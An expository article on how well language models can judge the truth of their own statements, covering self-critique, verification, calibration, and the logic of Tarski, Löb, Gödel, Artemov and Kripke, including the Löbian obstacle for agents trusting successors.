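# Limits on a model judging the truth of its own statements

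## How a model judges its own statements, and when the judgement is self-referential

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set these probabilities by training the program on very large collections of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The procedure has no built-in step that compares a sentence with the facts, and models still produce fluent but false statements. One common remedy is to have the model criticise its own answer, mark it right or wrong, or estimate the probability that it is correct.

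Two bodies of research bear on the limits of this remedy. Since the 1930s, logicians have proved that certain kinds of systems cannot correctly judge every statement they can express. More recently, researchers have measured how well actual models judge their own answers. The two mostly concern different statements, but they are easy to confuse because both involve a system that evaluates "its own" statements.

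### Critique, verification and confidence

Suppose a user asks who the third president of the United States was, and the model answers "James Monroe". (It was Thomas Jefferson; Monroe was the fifth.)

In self-critique, a model describes the faults in its own answer, usually in order to revise it. Asked what is wrong with "James Monroe", the model might reply that Monroe took office only in 1817, and then offer Jefferson instead. *Self-Refine* (2023), a method by Madaan and colleagues, turns this into a loop. The model answers a question, writes feedback on the answer, and then writes a revision, with the question and all the earlier text in its input at each step. It repeats the last two steps until the output meets a stopping condition. According to *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), this may be a fixed number of rounds or a sign that the text has stopped changing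 much. The same model performs all three steps, with a different prompt for each and no extra training. A shorter variant skips the written feedback. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sends the model its question and earlier answer with a single instruction to reconsider, and in some versions the model first has to choose between KEEP and CHANGE. The model gets no search results, tool output or hint about the right answer.

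In self-verification, the model gives only a verdict, correct or incorrect. Given the question and the wrong answer "James Monroe", a model that verifies well replies "incorrect". *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces what models know back to their training data, offers only these two options and compares the reply with an answer key. The model can accept a right answer, accept a wrong one, reject a right one or reject a wrong one. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the key, and it can overstate how well a model verifies. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and accepts all its own answers has a verification accuracy of 90%, even though it catches none of its errors.

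Self-reported confidence is the probability, in words or numbers, that the model states for its answer being correct. Here the model might reply "James Monroe, 40%". In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a request to four-option questions for a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 100 means complete certainty and 25 a random guess. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) instead show the model a proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measure the probability it assigns to "(A)" as the next token, which they call P(True). This method needs access to the token probabilities, which developers of commercial models often do not provide, whereas anyone can ask for a number in the text.

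These judgements are less self-referential than their names suggest, since as a first approximation a model judges its own answer much as it would judge anyone else's. Kadavath and colleagues note that an answer's validity is "an external fact" even when the model proposed the answer, because the question is about presidents rather than the model. They add that their models have no way to distinguish tokens they wrote from tokens someone else supplied. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports an experiment that trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict from an exam question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. The two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, and about equally good at predicting Llama's. When they could also see the answers, Qwen, the stronger model, judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. The question remains open,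 because Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that models had a small advantage in predicting their own success.

### Truth predicates and the two languages

The logical results need a few terms of their own. A truth predicate is an expression "is true" that applies to sentences and holds of exactly the true ones. The logician Alfred Tarski set the usual test for one. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, requires that an adequate definition of truth imply every sentence of the following pattern:

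"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

This pattern is informative because the left side names a sentence by putting it in quotation marks, while the right side uses the sentence itself. The pattern therefore links a remark about language to a remark about snow. It also works as two rules of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) calls capture and release. Capture lets one infer from a sentence that it is true, and release lets one infer the sentence from the statement that it is true.

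Tarski separates the object language, whose sentences are being judged, from the metalanguage used to judge them. *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with German as the object language and English as the metalanguage. Discussing the truth of the English remarks requires a further metalanguage, and so on. Tarski separated the two because he had proved that a sufficiently expressive language with ordinary logic cannot define its own truth predicate.

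A language model does not automatically have the separation. The answer "Thomas Jefferson was the third president" and the verdict "correct" are both in English, and the same system produces both. The verdict functions as a truth predicate, because a perfect verifier would return "correct" for that sentence if and only if Jefferson was the third president.

### Liars, truth-tellers and cycles that are harmless

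A sentence about its own truth can lead to a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". By the schema, L is true if and only if L is not true, so assuming either one implies the other. L is a liar sentence, one that says of itself that it is not true. An older form uses "false" in place of "not true", and one can avoid the contradiction in that form by holding that the sentence is neither true nor false. This doesn't work for L, because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true.

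The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", has the opposite defect. It can consistently be called either true or false, and nothing outside the sentence decides between the two. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, calls such sentences ungrounded. A sentence is grounded if its value is settled by an evaluation that starts with every statement about truth unknown.

Statements that refer to each other in a circle can still have consistent truth values. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gives three statements, where A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "A is false and B is true". Tracing the references one by one never reaches a result, because each statement's value depends on another's. Yet checking all eight combinations of truth values finds exactly one that is consistent, with A and B true and C false. Bae compares this to the equation x = 2x − 3, where repeated substitution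 for x on the right-hand side never ends, although x = 3 is a solution.

Paradoxical statements can't be identified by their wording alone. In Kripke's example, Jones makes the ordinary political remark that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Suppose this is Jones's only remark about Watergate, and Nixon's assertions about it are evenly split between true and false, except for one more, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Both men have then uttered paradoxes, possibly without knowing it. The same can happen when a chatbot ends a reply with the disclaimer "At least one statement in this reply is false." The disclaimer is true if an earlier statement is false, but it is a liar sentence if all the earlier statements are true.

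### A finished answer and a statement about its own verdict

*Pointers to Truth* (Gaifman, 1992) opens with two speakers. Jack says that what he is saying is nonsense, and Jill agrees that what he said is nonsense. Jack seems to have talked nonsense and Jill to have made a fair point, although both said the same thing about the same remark. Gaifman then gives a more precise version, in which line 1 reads "The sentence on line 1 is not true" and line 2 repeats it word for word. Evaluating line 1 requires first evaluating line 1, so the process loops and the sentence gets no truth value. Evaluating line 2 also requires evaluating line 1, but because line 1 fails to get a value, it is not true, and so line 2 is true. Gaifman therefore assigns truth values to particular occurrences of a sentence, which he calls tokens (not in the machine learning sense), since two occurrences with identical wording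 can differ in what they depend on.

Self-verification normally has the structure of line 2. If a model writes "James Monroe was the third president" and later judges that statement "incorrect", the verdict depends on the statement and on American history. The statement does not depend on the verdict, so there is no loop, even though one system produced both. Self-critique is not self-referential either, because each round of feedback is about the previous draft. The same is true of a confidence of 40% written on the same line as an answer, because the number refers only to the answer.

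A model cannot give a correct first verdict on the sentence "Your first verdict on this sentence will be 'incorrect'." If it replies "correct", the prediction has failed, so the verdict is wrong. If it replies "incorrect", the prediction has come true, so the verdict is again wrong. The sentence is circular because it is about the verdict that it will itself receive. Unlike the liar sentence, it is plainly true or false once the model has replied, because the first verdict is then a fact. Anyone else can judge it correctly, and so can the same model on a second pass. The model can also avoid error by abstaining, that is, by declining to give a definite answer. In that case the sentence is false, but the model has not judged it.

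When a model wrongly accepts "James Monroe" as an answer, self-reference doesn't explain the error. The model either lacked the fact or failed to use it. The proofs use circular sentences to show that no judge can give the right verdict on every sentence, including sentences about its own verdicts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A verdict is right or wrong, but a single stated probability is harder to mark. If a model gives 70% and the answer turns out wrong, that alone proves little. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the claims a model makes at 70%, about 70% should be right. Researchers often combine this with a score for each answer. The Brier score takes the stated probability p, sets y to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages (p − y)² over all the answers. Lower is better. For a model that states 80% twice and is right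 once:

right answer: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
wrong answer: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The average is 0.34. If the model had stated 50% both times, it would have scored 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues also give as the chance level for two-way questions. With four options, guessing at random and stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. The best models in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues reached 0.103.

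The score rewards honesty in a precise sense. Suppose an answer has a real chance q of being right and the model states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The model controls only the first term, and that term vanishes when p equals q. Shading the number up or down can only hurt. (The argument takes q as fixed whatever the model states, which not every situation allows.)

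A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that says 50% about every answer and gets half of them right has perfect calibration but a mediocre Brier score of 0.25. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses the Brier score because it penalises both poor calibration and a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

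### Formal limits, practical limits and the evidence for each

A formal limit is a bound proved from stated assumptions, and it holds for every system that meets them, so the assumptions matter as much as the conclusion. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) states a version of Tarski's result: a consistent theory of the kind it considers cannot contain a formula that satisfies the truth schema for every sentence of its own language. The result still allows a truth predicate for a restricted language, one in a stronger metalanguage, and a partial one that does not satisfy every instance of the schema. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Tarski's theorem, along with Martin Löb's theorem about what a system can prove about its own proofs, to generative models that reason in the language of formal arithmetic. A program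 that samples English sentences may not be such a system. Its output can contradict itself, and Tarski thought the question of consistency had no exact meaning for everyday language.

A practical limit is a shortfall observed in particular systems, which better training, information or tools may reduce. Zhang tested 29 openly available models and found that a second look at their answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. No theorem predicts that drop, and the same study also found large gains. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. A weakness that shrinks with training is not a formal limit, but one that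 persists is not necessarily a formal limit either, since every model tested so far might share a fault that nobody has yet tried hard to fix.

Tools can provide an external check, which is a test whose result does not come from the model being judged. Examples include running the model's code or passing its proof to a proof checker. Asking a second language model is also an external check, but Yin (2026) objects in *Grading the Graders* that the second model's verdict is not independent, because the two models tend to make the same kinds of mistakes.

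Only impossibility proofs can establish a formal limit. They cover systems nobody has built yet, but they don't show how often systems run into the limit in use. Existence proofs can refute a claimed limit. Kripke constructed a language that contains its own truth predicate but leaves some sentences without a truth value, which refutes the claim that no language can apply "true" to its own sentences. His construction gives no reason to think that any trained model has learned to behave that way.

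Studying actual models requires experiments, which depend heavily on their controls. Bae gave four models circular puzzles that each had exactly one solution, along with twin puzzles that had the same solution but no cycle. The models wrongly called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the twins. Without the twins, the puzzles' difficulty or odd wording could have explained the errors. The four models were open and of modest size by the standards of late 2026, and the result could differ for the next generation.

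Researchers measure a model's confidence by asking it many questions with known answers and comparing its stated probabilities with how often it is right. This shows how well the two match on questions of that sort, but not how the model produces the probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that a stated probability may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

Some researchers examine a model's internal states instead of relying on its output. Bae took the numbers that a model computes while it reads a puzzle and looked in them for a pattern that separates true from false simple arithmetic statements. The pattern revealed the answer for the matching puzzles without a cycle, but not for the circular puzzles. A positive result shows that the information is present in a form the researcher can extract, but not that the model uses it. If the result is negative, the model may still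 store the answer in some other form.

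## Impossibility proofs about truth and provability

Tarski's theorem and related theorems are about formal systems. A formal system has an exactly specified language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, and a computer can check whether a derivation follows the rules. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe addition and multiplication of the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). They include induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The sentences of PA are about numbers, so making one refer to a sentence takes some work.

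### Sentences as numbers

In 1931, Kurt Gödel gave every sentence of arithmetic a code number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 11, = has 12, and ¬ ("not") has 13. Then "0 = 0" has the code 111211, and its negation has 13111211. Relations between sentences become relations between numbers. For example, one sentence is the negation of another if its code is 13 followed by the other's code. Proofs are lists of sentences, so they have codes too, and checking a proof becomes a calculation. Peano arithmetic (PA) can express every such calculation.

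The diagonal lemma uses this coding to produce sentences that refer to themselves. For any property B that a formula of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves:

D if and only if the code of D has property B.

The construction of D uses a function called diag. Given the code of a formula with one variable x, diag puts that code in place of x and returns the code of the resulting sentence. If "x is even" has the code e, then diag(e) is the code of "e is even". Now let A(x) be the formula "diag(x) has property B", let a be its code, and let D be the sentence "diag(a) has property B". By definition, diag(a) is the code of the sentence that results from putting a in place of x in A(x), and that sentence is D. So D states that its own code has property B. It refers to that code by describing a calculation that produces it, without using the word "this" or containing a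 copy of itself.

From here on, True(S) is short for "the code of S satisfies the formula True(x)", and likewise for other formulas.

### Tarski's theorem and its assumptions

Tarski's theorem states that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. The proof is short given the diagonal lemma.

1. Suppose there were such a formula, True(x). Then for every sentence S of arithmetic, True(S) if and only if S.
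2. "Not True(x)" is also a formula of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. It yields a sentence L such that L if and only if not True(L).
3. L is a sentence of arithmetic, so step 1 covers it: True(L) if and only if L.
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 give: True(L) if and only if not True(L). This is a contradiction, so the formula does not exist.

Step 2 needs a language that can describe its own sentences, including the result of substituting a number into a formula. Some languages can refer to a sentence only by quoting it. No sentence in these languages can refer to itself, because a quotation is longer than the sentence inside it. Such languages can contain their own truth predicates, but they can't express generalisations about their sentences, such as "every theorem is true".

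Step 4 needs classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false and none is both. Kripke's construction gives up this assumption.

The proof also assumes that a single predicate must be right about every sentence. Without that requirement, arithmetic can define much of its own truth. Logicians rank sentences by quantifier complexity, roughly the number of times they switch between "there is" and "for every". A level 1 sentence has the form "there is an x that passes this test", where the test is a calculation. A level 2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that, for every y, x and y pass this test". Truth for level 1 is easy to define because a sentence is true if some number passes its test. Truth for level 2 then builds on level 1, since "for every y, x and y pass" is true exactly when the level 1 sentence "there is a y for which they fail" is false. Continuing in this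 way gives a partial truth predicate Tr_n for each level n. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) explains that PA proves "Tr_n(S) if and only if S" for every sentence S of level n.

These predicates also have liar sentences, but they cause no contradiction. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L_n that is true if and only if Tr_n does not hold of it. Tr_n begins with "there is", so its negation begins with "for every", which puts L_n outside level n. Since Tr_n holds only of level n sentences, it does not hold of L_n, and L_n is therefore true. The next predicate, Tr_(n+1), does hold of L_n. There is no last level, and no single formula can combine all the predicates, because it would define truth for the whole language, which Tarski proved impossible.

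Unlike the levels, a richer metalanguage can define truth for every sentence of arithmetic at once. Adding variables for sets of numbers to the language of arithmetic makes it possible to define a true sentence of arithmetic as a member of the set of sentences that obeys the usual rules for "not", "and", "for every" and so on. This definition doesn't cover the new sentences about sets.

### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

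Unlike truth, provability in PA can be expressed in arithmetic, because "S is provable in PA" means that some number is the code of a PA proof of S. Call the formula that expresses this Prov. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that holds if and only if PA does not prove it. If PA proved G, it would also prove Prov(G), since a proof can be checked by calculation, and Prov(G) contradicts G. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. There is no paradox, because a sentence can be true without being provable.

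The next results use three facts about Prov, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists for any sufficiently strong theory T:

- If T proves S, then T proves Prov(S).
- T proves: if Prov(S → R) and Prov(S), then Prov(R).
- T proves: if Prov(S), then Prov(Prov(S)).

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory T can prove the statement "if T proves S, then S" only when T also proves S itself. This holds even though the statement means only that any proof of S in T is right.

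The proof applies the diagonal lemma to the formula "if Prov(x), then S". This yields a sentence C for which T proves that C holds if and only if Prov(C) → S. C amounts to "if I am provable, then S". Now assume that T proves Prov(S) → S, and reason inside T. Suppose Prov(C). Since C implies Prov(C) → S, the first two facts give Prov(Prov(C) → S). The third fact gives Prov(Prov(C)), and together these give Prov(S). By the assumption, S follows. So T proves Prov(C) → S. This is equivalent to C, so T proves C, and by the first fact it proves Prov(C). From Prov(C) and Prov(C) → S, T proves S.

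Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when S is the false sentence 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", the standard way of stating that T is consistent, written Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1, so a consistent T can't prove Con(T).

The theorem depends on which formula represents provability. Grobner gives an example to which it does not apply. Let Prov* hold of a sentence if T proves it and it is not the sentence 0 = 1. T can then prove that 0 = 1 is not provable*, because the definition excludes it. If T is consistent, Prov* holds of exactly the sentences T proves. But Prov* violates the three conditions, and the same proof of "consistency" would work even if T were inconsistent.

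A reflection principle is a rule that links what a system proves to what it claims about its own proofs, and the most natural one is "whatever I prove is true". Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory T from proving every instance of this principle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this limit as a proof system being unable to trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". Adding the principle to T as a new axiom produces a stronger theory, but Löb's theorem applies to that theory's proofs too.

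T can't prove in general that S holds if some proof of S exists, but this restriction doesn't extend to particular proofs. For any particular number n, T does prove "if n is the code of a proof of S, then S". *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits Gödel with first noticing this. If n is the code of a proof of S, then T proves S by following that proof. If it isn't, T proves by calculation that it isn't. The conditional follows in either case.

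### Agents that rely on their successors

An agent that acts on proofs may need to trust proofs it has not seen. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that decide whether to build other agents much like themselves, and calls the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a theory T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that uses the same rule and the same theory. It must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe", so the obvious argument needs the premise "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every possible b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this premise only for actions it already proves safe. T can therefore prove the premise for every action only if it proves that every action is safe,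 in which case the rule excludes nothing.

The same difficulty arises when an agent rewrites its own code, because its later version is in effect a successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) argue in *Understanding Trust* that an agent generally can't avoid the difficulty by checking each of its successor's future actions beforehand, because it can't predict what a capable successor will do. They conclude that its trust has to come from general reasoning about how the successor works. The agent could instead give its successor a weaker theory that T can prove sound (a theory is sound if everything it proves is true), but then each generation's theory is weaker than the one before.

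Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they describe the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) presents two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. It also proposes letting the second agent prove theorems without acting on them, which is much less demanding because the first agent can check any proof it receives.

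In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with bounded memory and speed, so limited computing power doesn't remove the problem by itself. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which contain counterparts of the three conditions on Prov. Logics of knowledge also include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the language allows self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem and this axiom together imply that the agent knows everything, including contradictions. Logics of belief become inconsistent even with the weaker axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction, which is the counterpart of Con(T). The paper offers two modified logics that avoid the inconsistency.

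Probabilistic agents may be in a better position. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers have no reason to modify themselves. They acknowledge that these proofs assume a lot. One requires that the agent's separate choices never work against each other, and they call it "bold and unjustifiable" to build in such confidence in the agent's own decisions.

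### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

A system that can't certify its own truth may also make errors that never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem provides an example. Let N be the theory that consists of PA and one extra axiom, "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but the theorem implies that N is still consistent.

N is consistent. If it led to a contradiction, PA could refute the extra axiom and so prove Con(PA). By the second theorem, PA can prove Con(PA) only if PA is inconsistent, but PA is consistent because its axioms are true of the natural numbers. PA's consistency also means that N's extra axiom is a false statement about which proofs exist. N even proves its own inconsistency, because every PA proof is also an N proof.

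N proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. Yet for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, N also proves that this number does not code such a proof. This isn't a formal contradiction, because deriving one would take infinitely many steps. Logicians explain this with nonstandard models, which satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In a model of N, the code of the supposed proof of 0 = 1 is one of these extra numbers, so it doesn't correspond to any derivation that someone could write down.

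So a consistency check guarantees the truth of one kind of theorem, but not of all theorems. Suppose a consistent theory extending PA proves "every number passes this test", where the test is a calculation. If some number failed, the theory would also prove that it failed, and so would be inconsistent. The theorem is therefore true. Gadsby uses the fact that, over a weak base theory, the consistency of T is equivalent to the truth of all T's theorems of this form. Consistency does not guarantee the truth of theorems of the form "there is a number that passes this test", which is the form of N's false theorem.

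### Short proofs of bounded consistency

A consistent theory T covered by Gödel's second theorem cannot prove its own consistency, so logicians have looked for related statements that it can prove about itself. One is Con(T, n), the sentence "no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Even a very weak theory can prove this for any given n by listing all the candidate proofs and checking them, but the list grows exponentially with n. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pavel Pudlák proved that for a large class of natural theories, the length of the shortest proof of Con(T, n) in T itself grows at most polynomially with n.

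Partial truth predicates make the shorter proofs possible. A proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so one partial truth predicate is enough for all of them, as *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains. T can then prove that the axioms in the proof are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is false.

These proofs are of limited use to someone who doubts T, since they are proofs in T. Such a person would want a proof in a weaker system, but Pudlák and others conjecture that in weaker systems the proofs grow faster than any polynomial. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) concludes that, if so, any proof in the weaker system that is short enough to read would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

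### Weak theories that prove their own consistency

Dan Willard weakened the theory instead. His systems include an axiom that states their own consistency, so proving it takes one line. The diagonal lemma lets anyone add such an axiom to PA, but the resulting theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Willard found theories that remain consistent with such an axiom. They treat subtraction and division as basic operations and can't prove that every two numbers have a product, a fact the usual diagonal argument requires.

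Theories that escape Gödel's second incompleteness theorem can be strengthened only slightly before it applies to them. In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Willard (2020) considers such theories that use tableau proofs, a method that tries to construct a counterexample to a statement and counts the statement as proved when every attempt fails. In these theories the law of excluded middle, "S or not S", is normally a theorem. Willard shows that making it a logical axiom is enough for Gödel's theorem to apply again. Both versions accept the same law, so whether a theory escapes Gödel's theorem depends on the details of what counts as a proof.

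### Artemov's proof of consistency as a scheme

Sergei Artemov keeps PA at full strength and questions whether Con(PA) is the right sentence. It begins with "for every x", and PA has no means of restricting x to the ordinary numbers, so in a nonstandard model the sentence also covers the extra ones. Actual proofs are finite and have ordinary codes. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, concludes that the faithful way to state consistency in PA is a scheme, an infinite list of sentences:

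None of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 codes a proof of 0 = 1.

and so on. PA proves each sentence on the list by calculation. To prove the whole list at once, Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, follows a two-stage plan that he finds in David Hilbert's work. A selector proof consists of a computable function that turns any n into a PA proof of the nth sentence, together with one PA proof that the function always succeeds.

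His function works much like Pudlák's argument. Given a derivation, it calculates the complexity of its formulas, picks a partial truth predicate that covers them all, and shows line by line that each one is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the derivation can't end in it. Longer derivations may need higher truth predicates, so no finite set of PA's axioms is enough for all of them. Artemov points out that this is why the result doesn't conflict with Gödel. If a finite part of PA were enough, PA could combine the separate proofs into a proof of Con(PA). Grobner has extended the construction to other theories, including Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics.

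The dispute is about whether this amounts to a proof of consistency. Chow objected in *Forward* (2019), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that results of this kind were long known and that Artemov had added no new philosophical insight. The argument also has a gap where Löb's theorem applies. PA proves that, for every x, there is a PA proof that x is not a contradiction. Concluding that no x is a contradiction requires the further assumption that what PA proves is true. In his own 2025 paper, Artemov uses a partial truth predicate to write "every sentence in the scheme is true" as a single sentence of arithmetic, and shows that PA proves it equivalent to Con(PA). PA therefore can't prove that all the sentences in the scheme are true, even though it proves each one.

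Another objection is that inconsistent theories pass the same test. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), an exchange on the same mailing list, the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck considered PA with the added axiom 0 = 1. For any number n, if n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory, then the theory proves everything, including "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If n doesn't code such a proof, the theory proves that by calculation. A weak theory can carry out this argument, so it proves that the inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its own consistency scheme.

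Artemov replied that he rejects the notion Heck had described, and Heck answered that Artemov's proof is an informal version of the same thing. In his 2026 paper, Artemov accepts that the trick selector exists but excludes it, because he also requires a genuine mathematical argument that no derivation ends in a contradiction. The formal proof only shows that this argument uses nothing beyond PA. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem relies on a similar judgement, namely that Con(PA) expresses consistency and a contrived formula, such as one built on Prov*, does not. That is a fair point, but it means that the assurance comes from the informal argument and not the formal proof, even with a better selector. Grobner requires a selector to identify the axioms a derivation uses and prove them consistent, yet his theorem still covers every computably axiomatised extension of PA, including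 inconsistent ones.

Artemov's best argument is a comparison with induction. PA has no single sentence that states complete induction for every property, only a scheme with a separate instance for each formula, yet mathematicians readily say that PA proves complete induction. But consistency, unlike complete induction, can be stated as a single sentence in PA, and PA can't prove that sentence.

A theorem in Gadsby's paper shows how much a scheme proof establishes, though Gadsby takes no side in the dispute. T can prove the consistency of a theory W as a scheme exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". This is useful when W is a different theory, but the condition holds trivially when W is T itself, because it becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". The theorem also implies that T can't prove the consistency of T + Con(T) as a scheme. If it could, T + Con(T)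 would prove its own consistency as a single sentence, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

Artemov argues that his result removes a "perceived logical barrier" to automated provers and AI systems that verify themselves. The result lets a system certify, for any derivation it is given, that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. It would not help the agent building a successor, because that agent needs to infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe" without seeing the proof, and Grobner notes that a selector provides no general step from provability to truth.

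## Fixed-point theories that let a language speak of its own truth

Kripke avoided Tarski's theorem by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. This allowed him to construct a language with a single word "true" that can be applied to any of its sentences, including those that contain the word.

He wanted this partly because Tarski's separate levels fit ordinary talk badly. Suppose John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. A sentence in Tarski's hierarchy can describe only sentences on lower levels as true or false, so each man's remark would have to be on a higher level than the other's. Yet listeners can often work out who is right. If Dean has said at least one other thing about Watergate that is true, Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is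 also false, Dean's remark is true. The order in which the remarks can be evaluated depends on what else the two men have said, and neither could have fixed it in advance.

### Rules for sentences without a value

Kripke mainly uses the strong Kleene rules, devised by the logician Stephen Kleene. Kripke insists that "undecided" marks the absence of a truth value and is not a third truth value, much as the undefined result of dividing by zero is not an extra number.

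| P | Q | P or Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| true | undecided | true | undecided |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | undecided | undecided | false |
| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

A compound sentence gets a truth value as soon as the parts that have values determine it. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves an undecided sentence undecided. "There is" works like a long "or", and "for every" like a long "and".

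### Three sentences, round by round

Take these three sentences:

A: B is true.  
B: 2 + 2 = 4, or C is true.  
C: C is false.

At the start, no sentence of the form "S is true" or "S is false" has a value. Each round evaluates all three sentences, using the values from the end of the previous round.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Round 1 | undecided | true | undecided |
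| Round 2 | true | true | undecided |
| Round 3 | true | true | undecided |

In round one, B becomes true because 2 + 2 = 4 is true and an "or" sentence needs only one true part. A still has no value, because "B is true" had none when the round began. In round two, "B is true" has a value, so A becomes true. C depends only on itself and never gets a value. Round three changes nothing, so the process has reached a fixed point, an assignment that stays the same when every sentence is re-evaluated. The language contains its own truth predicate because, at a fixed point, a sentence S and the sentence "S is true" always have the same status.

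Kripke compares the rounds to the way someone might learn the word "true". The learner is told to call a sentence true exactly when they would assert the sentence itself. They can apply this rule immediately to "snow is white", then to "'snow is white' is true", and later to a sentence like "some sentence in yesterday's newspaper is true", if the newspaper printed "snow is white".

Once a sentence receives a value, it keeps that value in every later round. If the rules give a sentence a definite value while one of its parts is undecided, deciding that part does not change the value. For example, "true or undecided" is true, and it stays true whichever value the second part receives. The same holds for longer sentences because they combine these rules. Starting a round with more values can therefore add values at the end, but it cannot change or remove any. No sentence has a value before round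 one, so round one has nothing to contradict. Round two starts with the values from round one, so it repeats those results and may add others. The same argument applies to every later round.

The process must therefore stop, because every round that changes anything gives a value to at least one new sentence, and there are only so many sentences. For a finite set of n sentences that refer only to one another's truth and to known facts, the process reaches a fixed point within n rounds. Some sets need all n rounds, such as a chain that begins with "2 + 2 = 4" and continues with sentences that each read "The previous sentence is true." Each round then gives a value to exactly one more sentence.

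An infinite language may need more than finitely many rounds. If the chain never ends, "every sentence in the chain is true" remains undecided after every finite round. Kripke therefore combines the values from all the finite rounds and continues from there, numbering the later rounds with infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the natural numbers. The process still ends at a fixed point.

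### How the truth-teller differs from the liar

This is the least fixed point. Every other fixed point agrees with it wherever it assigns a value, and may assign values to more sentences. The grounded sentences are those that have a value in the least fixed point.

The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", is ungrounded. If the process starts with the truth-teller marked true and everything else undecided, it comes out true again in round one, since that is what it states, and the rounds lead to a fixed point in which it is true. Likewise, starting with it marked false leads to a fixed point in which it is false. The liar can't have either value at a fixed point, because either value for C implies the opposite one. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no value at any fixed point.

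| Sentence | Least fixed point | All fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| "2 + 2 = 4" is true. | true | true in all |
| This sentence is true. | undecided | true in some, false in others |
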